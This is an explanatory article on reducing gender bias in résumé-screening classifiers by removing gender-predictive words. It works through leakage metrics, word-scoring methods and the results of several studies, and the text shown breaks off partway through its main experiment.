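# Removing gender-predictive words to reduce bias in text classifiers, and where it stops working

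## How a text classifier learns gender, and what removing words is meant to do

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories, such as spam or legitimate mail, nurse or surgeon, and interview or rejection. Employers and job sites use text classifiers to screen résumés and match candidates with vacancies. Classifiers learn from past examples. If those examples are hiring decisions in which women fared worse than equally qualified men, the classifier can go on rating women lower, even when its input doesn't state the applicants' gender. One proposed remedy is to find the words that predict gender and delete them before the classifier processes the text. Most of the central experiments on this remedy date from 2018 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's large language models. More recently, researchers have begun to study the same questions in résumés written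 by language models.

Gender is, in this setting, a *protected attribute*: a personal characteristic that should not affect the decision. Race is another.

### From a résumé to a decision

Here is an invented résumé, short enough to follow word by word:

> Anna Reed. Software developer. Degree in computer science. One year as a receptionist, then four years writing Python and SQL for a hospital. Organized a women's coding group. Hobbies: ballet and chess.

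The simplest widely used method for classifying such a text is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in detail in *Speech and Language Processing*. A developer starts with a training set, say several thousand old résumés, each labelled with whether the applicant got a callback (an invitation to the next stage). The program splits every text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Tokens with positive weights raise the predicted chance of a callback, and those with negative weights lower it.

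To judge a new résumé, the classifier adds up the weights of the tokens in it, plus a constant that is the same for every résumé. The sum, z, can be any number, so the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. If the probability is above 0.5, the classifier outputs a callback. Otherwise, it outputs a rejection.

Suppose training has produced the weights below, with a constant of −0.3 and a weight of zero for every other token.

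| Token | Weight | What it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| python | +1.1 | job skill |
| sql | +0.7 | job skill |
| receptionist | −0.2 | earlier job |
| organized | −0.3 | choice of verb |
| anna | −0.4 | first name |
| ballet | −0.5 | hobby |
| women's | −0.9 | word that states gender |

Anna's total is −0.8, which gives a probability of 0.31 and a rejection. Daniel has the same degree and the same jobs, "led" a coding group, and lists wrestling instead of ballet. The model gives those words no weight, so his total is +1.3, his probability is 0.79, and he gets the callback.

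Neural networks use many layers of weights instead of a single weight per word, and they can take word order and context into account. "Organized" may then count differently beside "conference" than beside "bake sale". Jurafsky and Martin describe such a network as a series of logistic regressions stacked on top of each other. Like logistic regression, it learns its weights from past decisions.

### Two conditions for bias

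The classifier learned its negative weight on ballet from the labels, not from a rule someone wrote. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, a study of 709,000 résumés, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) argue that a model can learn this kind of bias only if the hiring data is biased and the model can tell men from women.

To see why, suppose recruiters called back 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally skilled women. Ten of the women, and none of the men, mention ballet. If recruiters ignored ballet itself, about four of those ten women (40%) got a callback, compared with 96 of the other 190 applicants (51%). Ballet is therefore correlated with rejection in the training data, and a classifier that fits the data well will give it a negative weight. If recruiters had called back 50 men and 50 women, the two rates would be equal and the weight would be near zero. If nothing in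 the résumés had differed between men and women, the labels would still reflect the recruiters' preference, but the model could not learn it from any token.

The two conditions also interact. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small neural network to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, a task with no inherent link to gender. They then trained a second classifier to recover the author's gender from the network's internal numbers. When men and women were spread evenly over both answers, the second classifier was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers skewed the data so that each answer came mostly from one gender, the figure rose to 64.0%. The network learned some gender information even when gender didn't help with the task, and more when it did. Gender would similarly help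 a screener predict the decisions in biased hiring records.

The best-known case is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article, describes the project based on anonymous accounts from five people familiar with it. Amazon's team began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. It trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. Each model recognised about 50,000 terms. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", for example in a mention of captaining a women's chess club, and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills, since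 so many applicants had them, and favoured résumés with verbs more common among male engineers, such as "executed" and "captured".

Parasurama and Sedoc read the case as an instance of both conditions, but Dastin's report documents the second much better than the first. Dastin reports that most résumés came from men but does not say how Amazon's recruiters had treated equally qualified women. If the models scored candidates by their resemblance to past applicants, a mostly male pool could have been enough to put women at a disadvantage, even if the records contained no unfair decisions. The report describes the training labels too vaguely to show whether the models worked this way.

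Amazon's engineers tried a form of word removal by editing the models to make them neutral to the particular terms they had found. According to Dastin's sources, the models could still have sorted candidates in other discriminatory ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, with results close to random, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

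### Why leaving out the gender field is not enough

Amazon's models had no explicit entry for gender, but a résumé is full of *proxies*, words or facts that are not the protected attribute but help to predict it. In Goizueta Business School's interview *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, Parasurama gives ballet and dancing as examples that point to women and wrestling as one that points to men. In these résumés, "married" and references to being a parent also point to men, though many people associate "married" with women's biographies. Parasurama suggests that fatherhood helps an applicant's image while motherhood harms it, so men mention their families and women leave them out. Someone who listed gendered words by intuition would probably label "married" as female or miss it.

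In September 2021, the Danish job portal Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender and removed names and photographs from the search results shown to recruiters. In 2023, it introduced a recommender model that compares the text of CVs and job postings. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, followed the recommender for 27 months and found that a woman's CV was about 64% as likely as a man's to appear among the 100 candidates it listed for a job. They suggest that the model may have learned habits from the years when recruiters still saw names and photographs.

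That explanation is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it. The comparison covers all CVs online at the time, regardless of occupation, so some of the gap may reflect the kinds of jobs companies were advertising. Kaya and Bogers also do not say whether the recommender itself reads names. Still, the company had removed gender from the form and the screen, and a large difference between men and women remained.

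*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) describes how orchestras hid auditioning musicians behind a curtain. The sound of a musician's shoes could still reveal their gender, so organisers rolled out a carpet or asked people to take their shoes off. *Scrubbing* a text is like putting up the curtain, because it removes only explicit indicators of gender, such as names, pronouns and titles. Scrubbing removes "Anna" from the invented résumé. With the weights unchanged, this raises the probability from 0.31 to 0.40, but the classifier still rejects the résumé.

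A longer list of words, a *lexicon*, also contains the proxies. Deleting "women's" and "ballet" as well brings Anna's probability to 0.73. Deleting "organized" too brings it to 0.79, the same as Daniel's. These figures use the old weights. A company that deletes the words and then trains a new model will get new weights, possibly on words that nobody thought to delete. "Receptionist" is harder to decide on because it hints at gender but is also part of Anna's work history.

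Removing gender-predictive words is meant to make a classifier's decisions independent of gender. Each decision depends only on the text the classifier receives. If that text is statistically independent of gender, meaning that no method could predict gender from it better than chance, then the decision is also independent of gender, and men and women get callbacks at the same rate. Elazar and Goldberg prove a version of this for a network's internal representation. In their setting, where the data is balanced on both the task and the protected attribute, perfect concealment also guarantees that qualified men and qualified women have the same chance of acceptance. They add that such concealment is very hard to achieve in practice. The proof does not cover text that still reveals something about gender, so researchers need to measure how much is left.

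### Measuring what the text still reveals

*Leakage* is how well the protected attribute can be predicted from the remaining text. To measure it, researchers take documents whose authors' gender they know, delete the chosen words, and train a *leakage classifier*, a model used only to predict gender. They then score it on documents it did not see in training.

A weak leakage classifier can make a text look safer than it is. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, a 2018 paper on hiding personal attributes from an attacker, treats the failure of a single attacker as insufficient evidence that the information is secure. A low leakage score therefore means only that one model found little, while a high score is firmer evidence because it shows that the information is there.

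The most common score is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Google's *Classification*, a page from a machine-learning course, explains it as the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Suppose a leakage classifier reads five résumés and estimates the probability that a woman wrote each one.

| Résumé | Actual gender | Predicted probability of "woman" |
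| --- | --- | --- |
| A | woman | 0.9 |
| B | woman | 0.7 |
| C | man | 0.6 |
| D | woman | 0.4 |
| E | man | 0.2 |

Three women and two men make six pairs of one woman and one man. The woman has the higher number in five of them; the exception is D against C. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 would also fail to hide gender, because a reader could recover it by reversing the ranking.

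Some studies report the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) instead, which measures agreement between predicted and true classes. It needs a yes-or-no prediction for each document, so the probabilities first have to pass through a cut-off. With TP and TN for the correct "woman" and "man" predictions, and FP and FN for the wrong ones, Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, give the formula as

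MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

An MCC of 0 is no better than guessing, 1 means every prediction is right, and −1 means every prediction is wrong. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier above gets A, B and E right and C and D wrong, so its MCC is (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) / √(3 × 3 × 2 × 2) = 1/6, or 0.17. If the cut-off moves down to 0.3, the classifier also gets D right and the MCC rises to 0.61, while the AUROC stays at 0.83. An MCC from one study that is lower than an AUROC from another is therefore not evidence of less leakage.

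*Task accuracy* is how well the screening classifier does its job, such as predicting callbacks or recognising someone's occupation. Studies measure it with AUROC, MCC and other metrics. The plain share of correct answers can make a model look better than it is when one outcome is rare. For example, if 5 applicants in 100 get a callback, a program that rejects everybody is right 95% of the time. Chicco and Jurman prefer the MCC partly for this reason.

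### Where the gender labels come from

All these measurements require a gender label for each person, and most studies record only men and women. Parasurama and Sedoc used applicants' self-reported gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns in online biographies, reasoning that people usually write these about themselves in the third person. Elazar and Goldberg used a set of Twitter accounts for which annotators had judged gender from each person's name and photograph, dropping unclear cases. Kaya and Bogers used self-reported gender for 41% of the CVs and labelled another 36% by first name, leaving the rest unlabelled. Where they could check the name method against self-reports, it was almost always right, but it produced no label for about one person in twenty.

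In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models anonymous job profiles with male or female names and had the models write German résumés. No real person could be asked their gender, so "gender" in that paper means the gender that a name suggests.

De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that a binary scheme erases people who do not fit it. Elazar and Goldberg defend it as a useful approximation because many real decisions still depend on the two categories. Both points seem right, but dropping unclear cases leaves the people whose gender is easiest to infer, so a leakage score may not apply to everyone else. These studies measure neither leakage nor unfair treatment for non-binary applicants.

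### Leakage, task accuracy and fair decisions

The *fairness of decisions* is separate from leakage and task accuracy. Researchers measure it by comparing outcomes, such as callback rates or the *true positive rate gap*, which is the difference between men and women in the share of qualified people the classifier correctly identifies. Low leakage may lead to fair decisions, but either can occur without the other. Leininger and colleagues removed names and gendered word forms from their résumés and still predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.90 on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They call such leakage a prerequisite for biased outcomes but do not treat it as evidence of them, because a screener may ignore the words that reveal gender.

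A screener that receives blank pages leaks nothing and treats everyone alike, but it is useless for choosing between applicants. Task accuracy can also mislead. When the "correct" answers are the callbacks of recruiters who favoured men, a model scores higher by copying that preference. If those recruiters turned Anna down because she is a woman, rejecting her counts as the correct answer.

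## Building the word list and taking the words out

To build and apply a word list, a developer collects texts labelled with each author's gender, scores every token by how well it predicts gender, ranks the tokens by score, chooses a cutoff, and removes the tokens above it from every text the classifier will process. The simplest lists need no scoring because a person writes them from general knowledge.

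Words should be scored on separate texts from those used to measure leakage. In any collection, some words look gendered by chance, and deleting them lowers leakage only in that collection. In *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021) scored and removed words from a whole collection of hospital notes before dividing it into training and test documents. The choice of words therefore depended partly on the test documents, which may make the removal look somewhat more effective than it would be on new notes.

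### Hand-made lists

Parasurama and Sedoc first removed identifiers from each résumé. They searched for the applicant's own name, ran a program that recognises names in general, and took out email addresses, LinkedIn IDs and web links. They then removed 29 words that state gender, including "she", "him", "girls", "waitress", "salesman", "fraternity" and "sorority". Finally, they removed every hobby on Wikipedia's list of hobbies.

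Lists of gender-predictive words have gaps. One list included "he", "she", "her" and "him" but not "his", "mother" and "father" but not "mom" or "brother", and "waitress" but not "actress". When BigBird, a neural network for long documents, was trained to predict gender from the remaining text, all four missing words were among its most predictive tokens. So were "gamma", "chi" and "tau", probably because American fraternities and sororities take their names from Greek letters. "Ballet" was the third most predictive token for women, even though hobbies were supposed to have been removed.

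Longer lists miss fewer gendered words. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), Alexander, Pal and colleagues worked with 8,992 letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme. They merged two published lists of gendered terms and wrote search patterns that also catch plurals, contractions and attached punctuation, such as "she's" and "mothers!".

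Even a complete list matches strings of letters, not meanings, so it cannot distinguish the name Grace from a grace period. A language model can use context to tell them apart. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used language models to find and change pronouns, titles, family terms, gendered occupations and single-sex organisations in 1,112 applications to a master's programme, producing a male and a female version of each. Making a neutral version would involve much the same task of finding the cues. Switching an application from female to male cues, including the name, raised a model's estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 91 percentage points on average.

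Explicit cues strongly predict gender, but removing them leaves many other clues. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) predicted gender from 24,000 synthetic CVs, half of them men's, using nine programs that convert text to numbers. Their predictions were right 97% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies, and still 75% to 80% of the time after scrubbing. A developer needs data to find the remaining words that reveal gender.

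### Scoring words by counting them

Suppose a developer has 1,000 résumés from men and 1,000 from women, and counts how many résumés in each group contain a given word. The counts below are invented. A positive score means the word predicts that a résumé is a woman's, and a negative score means it predicts a man's.

| Word | Men | Women | Difference (percentage points) | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
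| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| skincare | 0 | 6 | +0.6 | +2.57 | +1.8 |
| ballet | 2 | 18 | +1.6 | +2.02 | +3.0 |
| organized | 300 | 400 | +10.0 | +0.44 | +4.7 |
| python | 500 | 440 | −6.0 | −0.24 | −2.7 |

The simplest score is the difference between the two shares. It puts "organized" at the top and "skincare" at the bottom, because a word that only 20 people use can't produce a large difference, however gendered it is.

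The *log-odds ratio* compares the odds of finding the word in each group. If w of W women and m of M men use it,

log-odds ratio = ln[(w + 0.5) / (W − w + 0.5)] − ln[(m + 0.5) / (M − m + 0.5)].

The added 0.5 prevents an infinite score when one group never uses the word. This score reverses the order of the first three words, so "skincare" now ranks first, based on six résumés.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, ran into both problems when they looked for words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. Ranking words by the difference in proportions produced lists full of "to", "the" and "and". Odds ratios ranked some odd words above informative ones. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4.

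A common remedy is to ignore words below some minimum count. Monroe and colleagues object that this removes only the worst cases and leaves the words just above the minimum at the top of the ranking. With a minimum of ten résumés, "skincare" would drop out of the table and "ballet" would take its place. They also oppose discarding very common words such as "the" beforehand. Standard lists of such words include pronouns, so a developer who discards every listed word before scoring will never see "her" in the ranking.

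Their own correction divides the log-odds ratio by its estimated standard error, the typical size of its random variation:

z = log-odds ratio / √[1/(w + 0.5) + 1/(W − w + 0.5) + 1/(m + 0.5) + 1/(M − m + 0.5)].

For "skincare", the standard error is 1.47, and dividing the log-odds ratio of 2.57 by it gives a z-score of 1.8. For "organized", the standard error is 0.09, so the small log-odds ratio gives a z-score of 4.7. A developer could list every word with a z-score beyond ±1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The list would then include "ballet" but not "skincare". But even if no word in a 20,000-word vocabulary were connected to gender, about 1,000 would pass by chance.

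Whether "ballet" or "organized" should rank higher on the word list depends on whether it matters more to remove a strong clue to a few people's gender or a weak clue to many people's. "Ballet" appears in only 20 of the 2,000 résumés, but guessing that the writer is a woman is right 90% of the time in those résumés. "Organized" appears in 700, but the same guess is right only 57% of the time.

### Scores from a trained classifier

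Counting treats each word separately. A logistic regression trained to predict gender weighs all the words together, and its weights can serve as scores. Leininger and colleagues used a version that also penalises the weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + c × (sum of the absolute values of the weights),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. A word then has to reduce the prediction error enough to justify a weight, and most words end up with a weight of exactly zero. The ranking cuts itself, in effect, at a point that depends on c. To avoid words that were useful only by luck, they repeated the procedure on 30 different divisions of the data and looked for words that came up every time.

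For résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, an average of about five words per run kept nonzero weights, and those were enough for the AUROC of 0.90. The list can leave out other words that also reveal gender. If "ballet" and "dance" nearly always occur together, a model needs only one of them, and the penalty tends to push the other's weight to zero, which keeps it off the list.

Monroe and colleagues make a more basic objection, that scores of this type reverse cause and effect. Senators choose words because of their party, but the scores are based on predicting party from words. This is a serious problem when the goal is to describe how two groups speak. It matters less for a lexicon, because the developer wants to prevent that kind of prediction.

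A neural network has no single weight per word that could serve as a score. *SHAP values* (Shapley additive explanations) get around this by comparing the model's output with and without the word, averaged over the possible combinations of other words. For word i in a text of n words,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)].

Here, S is a set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it, f(S) is the model's output when it receives only those words, and the sum runs over every possible S.

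For a text of two words, "organized" and "ballet", a model might put the probability of "woman" at 0.50 with neither word, 0.60 with "organized" alone, 0.80 with "ballet" alone and 0.84 with both. "Ballet" raises the probability by 0.30 if it is added first and by 0.24 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.27. For "organized", the increases are 0.10 and 0.04, so its value is 0.07. The two values add up to 0.34, the full rise from 0.50 to 0.84. Each extra word doubles the number of combinations, so programs estimate the values for longer texts. Even estimating them takes a lot of computation. Alexander and colleagues did it for all their letters with two small models but for only 100 letters with the larger Llama 2.

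A SHAP value applies to one word in one text, so a developer has to combine the values from many texts to rank a vocabulary. The developer must again decide how to weigh rare words against common ones. Suppose the two values above held in every résumé from the table. The sum for "ballet" would be 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 and the sum for "organized" would be 700 × 0.07 = 49, so "organized" would rank first. Averaging over only the résumés that contain each word would rank "ballet" first.

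SHAP values also describe a particular model, not the language as a whole, so a word with a value near zero in one model can still be useful to another. Many models also split unusual words into pieces, and Alexander and colleagues found that the values assigned to the pieces sometimes don't fit the whole word.

They compared SHAP with *tf-idf* (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which gives a word a high value in a document if the word is frequent there and rare in other documents. To calculate it, they merged all the women's letters into one document and all the men's into another. Monroe and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that tf-idf breaks down with only two documents. In its usual form it picks out only the words that one side never uses, and in a simpler form it is almost the same as a difference in proportions.

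The two scores produced very different lists. The ten words that most affected one model's predictions included "support", "research" and "year" on the tf-idf list and "liked", "impressed" and "bedside" on the SHAP list, with no word in common. Neither list was clearly better at hiding gender. When the team masked each list in turn and retrained the models, masking the SHAP list hindered DistilBERT slightly more, while masking the tf-idf list hindered RoBERTa, another small language model, slightly more.

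### Rank-turbulence divergence

The scores so far come down on one side or the other of the conflict between rare and common words, or settle it with a fixed formula. *Rank-turbulence divergence* has a dial for it. Dodds, Minot and colleagues (2020), in *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence*, designed it to compare any two ranked lists, such as the popularity of baby names in two different years. The developer ranks all words by frequency, once for men and once for women, with the most frequent word at rank 1. Tied words share an average rank, and words that one group never uses share last place in that group. A word with ranks r₁ and r₂ then contributes

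[(α + 1) / α] × |1/r₁^α − 1/r₂^α|^(1/(α + 1))

to the total divergence between the groups. The original version divides all contributions by the total for two lists with no words in common. This keeps the total between 0 and 1 and doesn't affect the order of the words.

The dial is α. Suppose that "organized" ranks 60th among women and 90th among men, while "ballet" ranks 4,000th and 15,000th.

| Setting | organized | ballet |
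| --- | --- | --- |
| α close to 0 | 0.41 | 1.32 |
| α = 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| α = 1 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

When α is near zero, the contribution depends only on the ratio of the ranks, and "ballet" contributes far more. As α grows, common words come to contribute the most. Dodds and colleagues settled on 1/3 for their comparison of Twitter posts because the resulting word list looked balanced to them, and Minot and colleagues checked by eye that the same value suited their hospital notes. The choice is reasonable, but it is a judgement, and another value would produce a different lexicon. *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (St-Onge, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) describes Matlab, JavaScript and Python programs that can be used to try several values.

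Minot and colleagues sorted the words from the largest contribution to the smallest and went down the list until the contributions added up to 10% of the total divergence, then 20%, and so on. In MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, the first 10% came from 268 words. Pronouns were at the top, and "husband", "daughter" and "hysterectomy" also ranked high. Each further 10% takes more words than the one before, because the contributions get smaller. Removing the words behind up to 30% of the divergence left the length of the notes fairly stable, but larger cuts drastically shortened many of them.

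The score measures how far words differ in rank, not how much they help a classifier, so words that account for ten per cent of the divergence do not necessarily account for ten per cent of the leakage.

### Comparing people in the same job

A word can also score high because men and women hold different jobs. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 women and 100 of the 1,000 men are nurses, and that 90% of the nurses of either gender mention "patients", while nobody else does. The word is then in 360 women's résumés and 90 men's. Its z-score is 13.5, far above any in the earlier table. Among the nurses, though, the word doesn't help predict gender, so an employer choosing between them would lose relevant information by removing it without hiding anything about their gender.

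The solution is to score words by comparing people with similar work. Parasurama and Sedoc paired men's and women's résumés with similar experience, education and skills before training the model that supplied their SHAP values. Similarly, Monroe and colleagues compared only speeches on a single topic, so that a party's favourite subjects would not be mistaken for its way of speaking.

Pairing does not remove every job word. In the matched résumés, "receptionist", "secretarial" and "preschool" still predicted women, and "forklift" and "sergeant" still predicted men, because the people in each pair had similar overall skills but not identical careers. Whether such a word should be removed depends on the vacancy. Experience as a receptionist is a real qualification for a front-desk job but matters much less for a programming job. A single lexicon for all vacancies has to either keep the word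 for both jobs or remove it for both.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

Once the list is complete, the developer's simplest option is *deletion*. Minot and colleagues replaced each listed word with a space, knowing that this would damage the sentences. A classifier that only counts words loses just the deleted words, but one that uses context also loses the structure around them. For example, Anna's "Organized a women's coding group" becomes "a coding group", with no verb to show what she did.

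*Masking* replaces each removed word with a placeholder, so the structure of the text remains visible. Parasurama and Sedoc masked names and addresses. But a placeholder can itself signal gender. If the lexicon contains "organized", "women's" and "ballet" but not "wrestling", Anna's résumé has three placeholders and Daniel's has none, not counting those for their names. A classifier that can count placeholders can then guess their genders. Deletion avoids this, although the shorter text may still be a faint clue.

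A placeholder may also confuse the model. Llama 2 has no built-in mask, so Alexander and colleagues used its marker for unknown words. The retrained model's score for predicting gender fell sharply, but not necessarily because the text had become neutral. The model could have been labelling almost everyone a man, which would explain why its accuracy was 69%, the same as the share of men in the data, and why it recognised the two genders at an average rate of 50%.

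*Replacement* substitutes a neutral word and keeps more of the meaning. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys give the examples of "parent" for "mother" and "firefighter" for "fireman". Pronouns are harder to replace because changing "she was" to "they was" breaks the grammar. Alexander and colleagues therefore changed all the male terms to female ones, so that every letter seemed to describe a woman. The letters stayed readable, and "she" no longer distinguished women from men.

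A neutral word hides gender only if it appears equally often in texts about men and women. German has two gendered words for a specialist, *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau*, and a neutral one, *Fachkraft*. Leininger and colleagues merged the gendered words into a combined form, "Fach-mann/-frau", and left *Fachkraft* alone. In GPT-4o-mini's résumés, *Fachkraft* predicted a female name and the combined form a male one in all 30 runs, because the model had used *Fachkraft* more often for women. Merging only the gendered words left that difference in place. Mapping all three words to one form would have removed it, but the developer would need to find every synonym. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, also used *Profi* ("pro") more often for men.

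### Lowering a word's weight

Removal either deletes a word or leaves it unchanged. *Mitigating Demographic Bias in AI-based Resume Filtering* (Deshpande, Pan and Foulds, 2020) presents a method called *fair-tf-idf*, which instead lowers a word's influence in proportion to how unevenly groups use it. The paper's protected attribute was national origin, but the calculation is the same for gender.

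Fair-tf-idf modifies a program that matches résumés to job postings. The program turns each text into a list of tf-idf values, one per word, and selects the résumés whose lists are most similar to the posting's. Fair-tf-idf multiplies each value by the word's *p-ratio*, which is the share of people using the word in the group that uses it least, divided by the share in the group that uses it most. In the invented table, "python" has a p-ratio of 440/500 = 0.88, "organized" has 0.75, "ballet" has 0.11 and "skincare" has 0. A word keeps its full value if all groups use it equally and drops to zero if one group never uses it.

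This plain version has an unwanted side effect. Words such as "and" have p-ratios close to 1, so they gain influence relative to almost everything else. Deshpande and colleagues therefore pass the p-ratio through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

multiplier = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(p-ratio − τ))).

The tolerance τ is the p-ratio at which a word keeps half its value, and λ sets the steepness of the curve. With τ = 0.6 and λ = 50, "organized" keeps 99.9% of its value and "ballet" keeps almost none, so the method is close to ordinary deletion with a cut-off at 0.6. With λ = 10, the curve is more gradual, and "organized" keeps 82%.

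The method was tested on nine job postings and 135 résumés for finance and accounting jobs in Singapore, 45 each from people of Chinese, Indian and Malaysian origin. Three annotators judged whether each candidate was qualified, and accuracy is the percentage of selected candidates judged qualified. The fairness measure is the selection rate of the least successful group divided by that of the most successful. A US guideline treats values below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The ratios in the table are the lowest share divided by the highest.

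| Method | China | India | Malaysia | Ratio of shares | Reported overall fairness | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tf-idf | 11.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 90.0% |
| Fair-tf-idf | 25.5% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 0.62 | 0.37 | 73.3% |
| Fair-tf-idf with sigmoid (λ = 50, τ = 0.6) | 26.7% | 31.1% | 42.2% | 0.63 | 0.92 | 86.7%, but with λ = 55, τ = 0.32 |
| Equal quotas | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 | 1 | 76.7% |

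The reported fairness of 0.923 for the sigmoid version does not match the selection shares. All three groups are the same size, so the ratio of the shares, 0.63, should equal the ratio of the selection rates. The separate results for Chinese, Indian and Malaysian postings are 0.50, 0.46 and 0.46, which cannot average to 0.923. The figure for ordinary tf-idf has the same problem. Going by the shares, the method made selection much more even but did not raise fairness to 0.8, and the sigmoid version was barely fairer than the plain one.

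The accuracy of 86.7% comes from a filter with a tolerance of 0.32. This keeps more words than the tolerance of 0.6 used in the table, so the version in the table may well be less accurate. The paper's claim of excellent fairness with little loss of accuracy thus combines results from two different filters. The sample is also small, and the annotators agreed only moderately about who was qualified.

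Still, the method picked sensible words. "China" and "Kong" (from Hong Kong) dropped out of the ten most important words in the Chinese résumés, while "financial" and "management" stayed. Equal quotas achieve perfect parity by definition, but they require each new applicant's origin. Fair-tf-idf requires origins only for the résumés used to calculate the p-ratios.

The p-ratio ignores sample size, so it has the same weakness with rare words as the log-odds ratio, and this problem would carry over to gender. With 45 people per group, a technical term that happens to be missing from one group gets a p-ratio of zero.

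The other difficulty is that a trained classifier can compensate for the lowered values. The matching program in Singapore only compared lists of numbers, so a lower value meant less influence. But if the developer halves the value for "ballet" before training a logistic regression, training can double the word's weight and leave the predictions unchanged. A penalty on large weights makes this harder. A multiplier close to zero makes it impractical, but using one is nearly the same as deleting the word.

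## Removing up to 40,000 words from résumés: the main experiment

After applying their hand-made lists, Parasurama and Sedoc deleted up to 40,000 words that predict gender. They then measured how much the remaining text revealed about gender and how well a screening model could still predict callbacks. The first version of the study appeared in December 2021 as *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*. These larger removals are in the final version of July 2022, which has a different title. A one-page workshop abstract from the same month, Parasurama and Sedoc (2022), keeps the old title and the older results.

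### The applicants

The 709,000 résumés came from applicants to eight US information-technology firms. The data also included each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the application led to a callback, a combination that researchers often lack. Alexander and colleagues, for instance, had letters of recommendation but not admission decisions, so they could measure leakage but not how it related to outcomes.

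Parasurama and Sedoc paired men and women with similar experience, degrees, fields of study and skills, which left 348,000 résumés, just under half of the pool. The matched results describe only the part of the pool where men's and women's backgrounds overlap.

### How much gender remained

The first leakage classifier was a logistic regression on tf-idf values, in effect a word-count model. Parasurama and Sedoc chose it after comparing it with several alternatives, including random forests and a small neural network. They later switched to BigBird, the neural network for long documents.

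| Résumés | Leakage classifier | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All résumés, full text | word counts | 0.88 |
| Matched résumés, full text | word counts | 0.85 |
| Names and other identifiers removed | word counts | 0.78 |
| Gendered words also removed | word counts | 0.75 |
| Hobbies also removed | word counts | 0.75 |
| Same text | BigBird | 0.82 |
| 10,000 predictive words also removed | BigBird | 0.72 |
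| 20,000 removed | BigBird | 0.64 |
| 40,000 removed | BigBird | 0.54 |

The starting value of 0.88 may seem low for text that still contains names. When Alexander and colleagues removed only the names from letters of recommendation, DistilBERT identified the applicant's gender 99.9% of the time. But those letters refer to the applicant as "he" or "she" throughout, while people seldom use either word for themselves in a résumé. A word-count model also has to see a first name several times in training before it can give it a reliable weight.

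Matching lowered the AUROC by only 0.03, but the classifier could still use the names, so the small drop doesn't show that differences in background hardly matter. Yang, Njoto and colleagues (2022) made a better comparison in *Professional Presentation and Projected Power*. They paid 2,000 working Americans to submit CVs, asking them to copy from their existing ones but leave out their names, and kept 1,789. They trained classifiers to predict gender and scored them by macro-F1, which averages performance on men and women and is about 0.5 for random guessing. Logistic regression scored 0.72 on the whole set, and 0.66 when each of 16 occupations had equal numbers of men and women. Some of that drop may come from having fewer CVs to learn from, since balancing cut the set from 1,503 usable CVs to 1,118. Still, occupation seems to account for part of the signal, though far from all of it.

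Removing names and other identifiers had the largest effect of the hand-made steps, lowering the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.78. This seems to conflict with Parasurama's remark in the Goizueta Business School interview that removing names "does very little". The remark makes more sense if it refers to how much gender information remains, since 0.78 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yang and colleagues found that masking names and pronouns made almost no difference to logistic regression, but their participants had already been told to omit their names, so the result gives little idea of what removing names does to an ordinary résumé.

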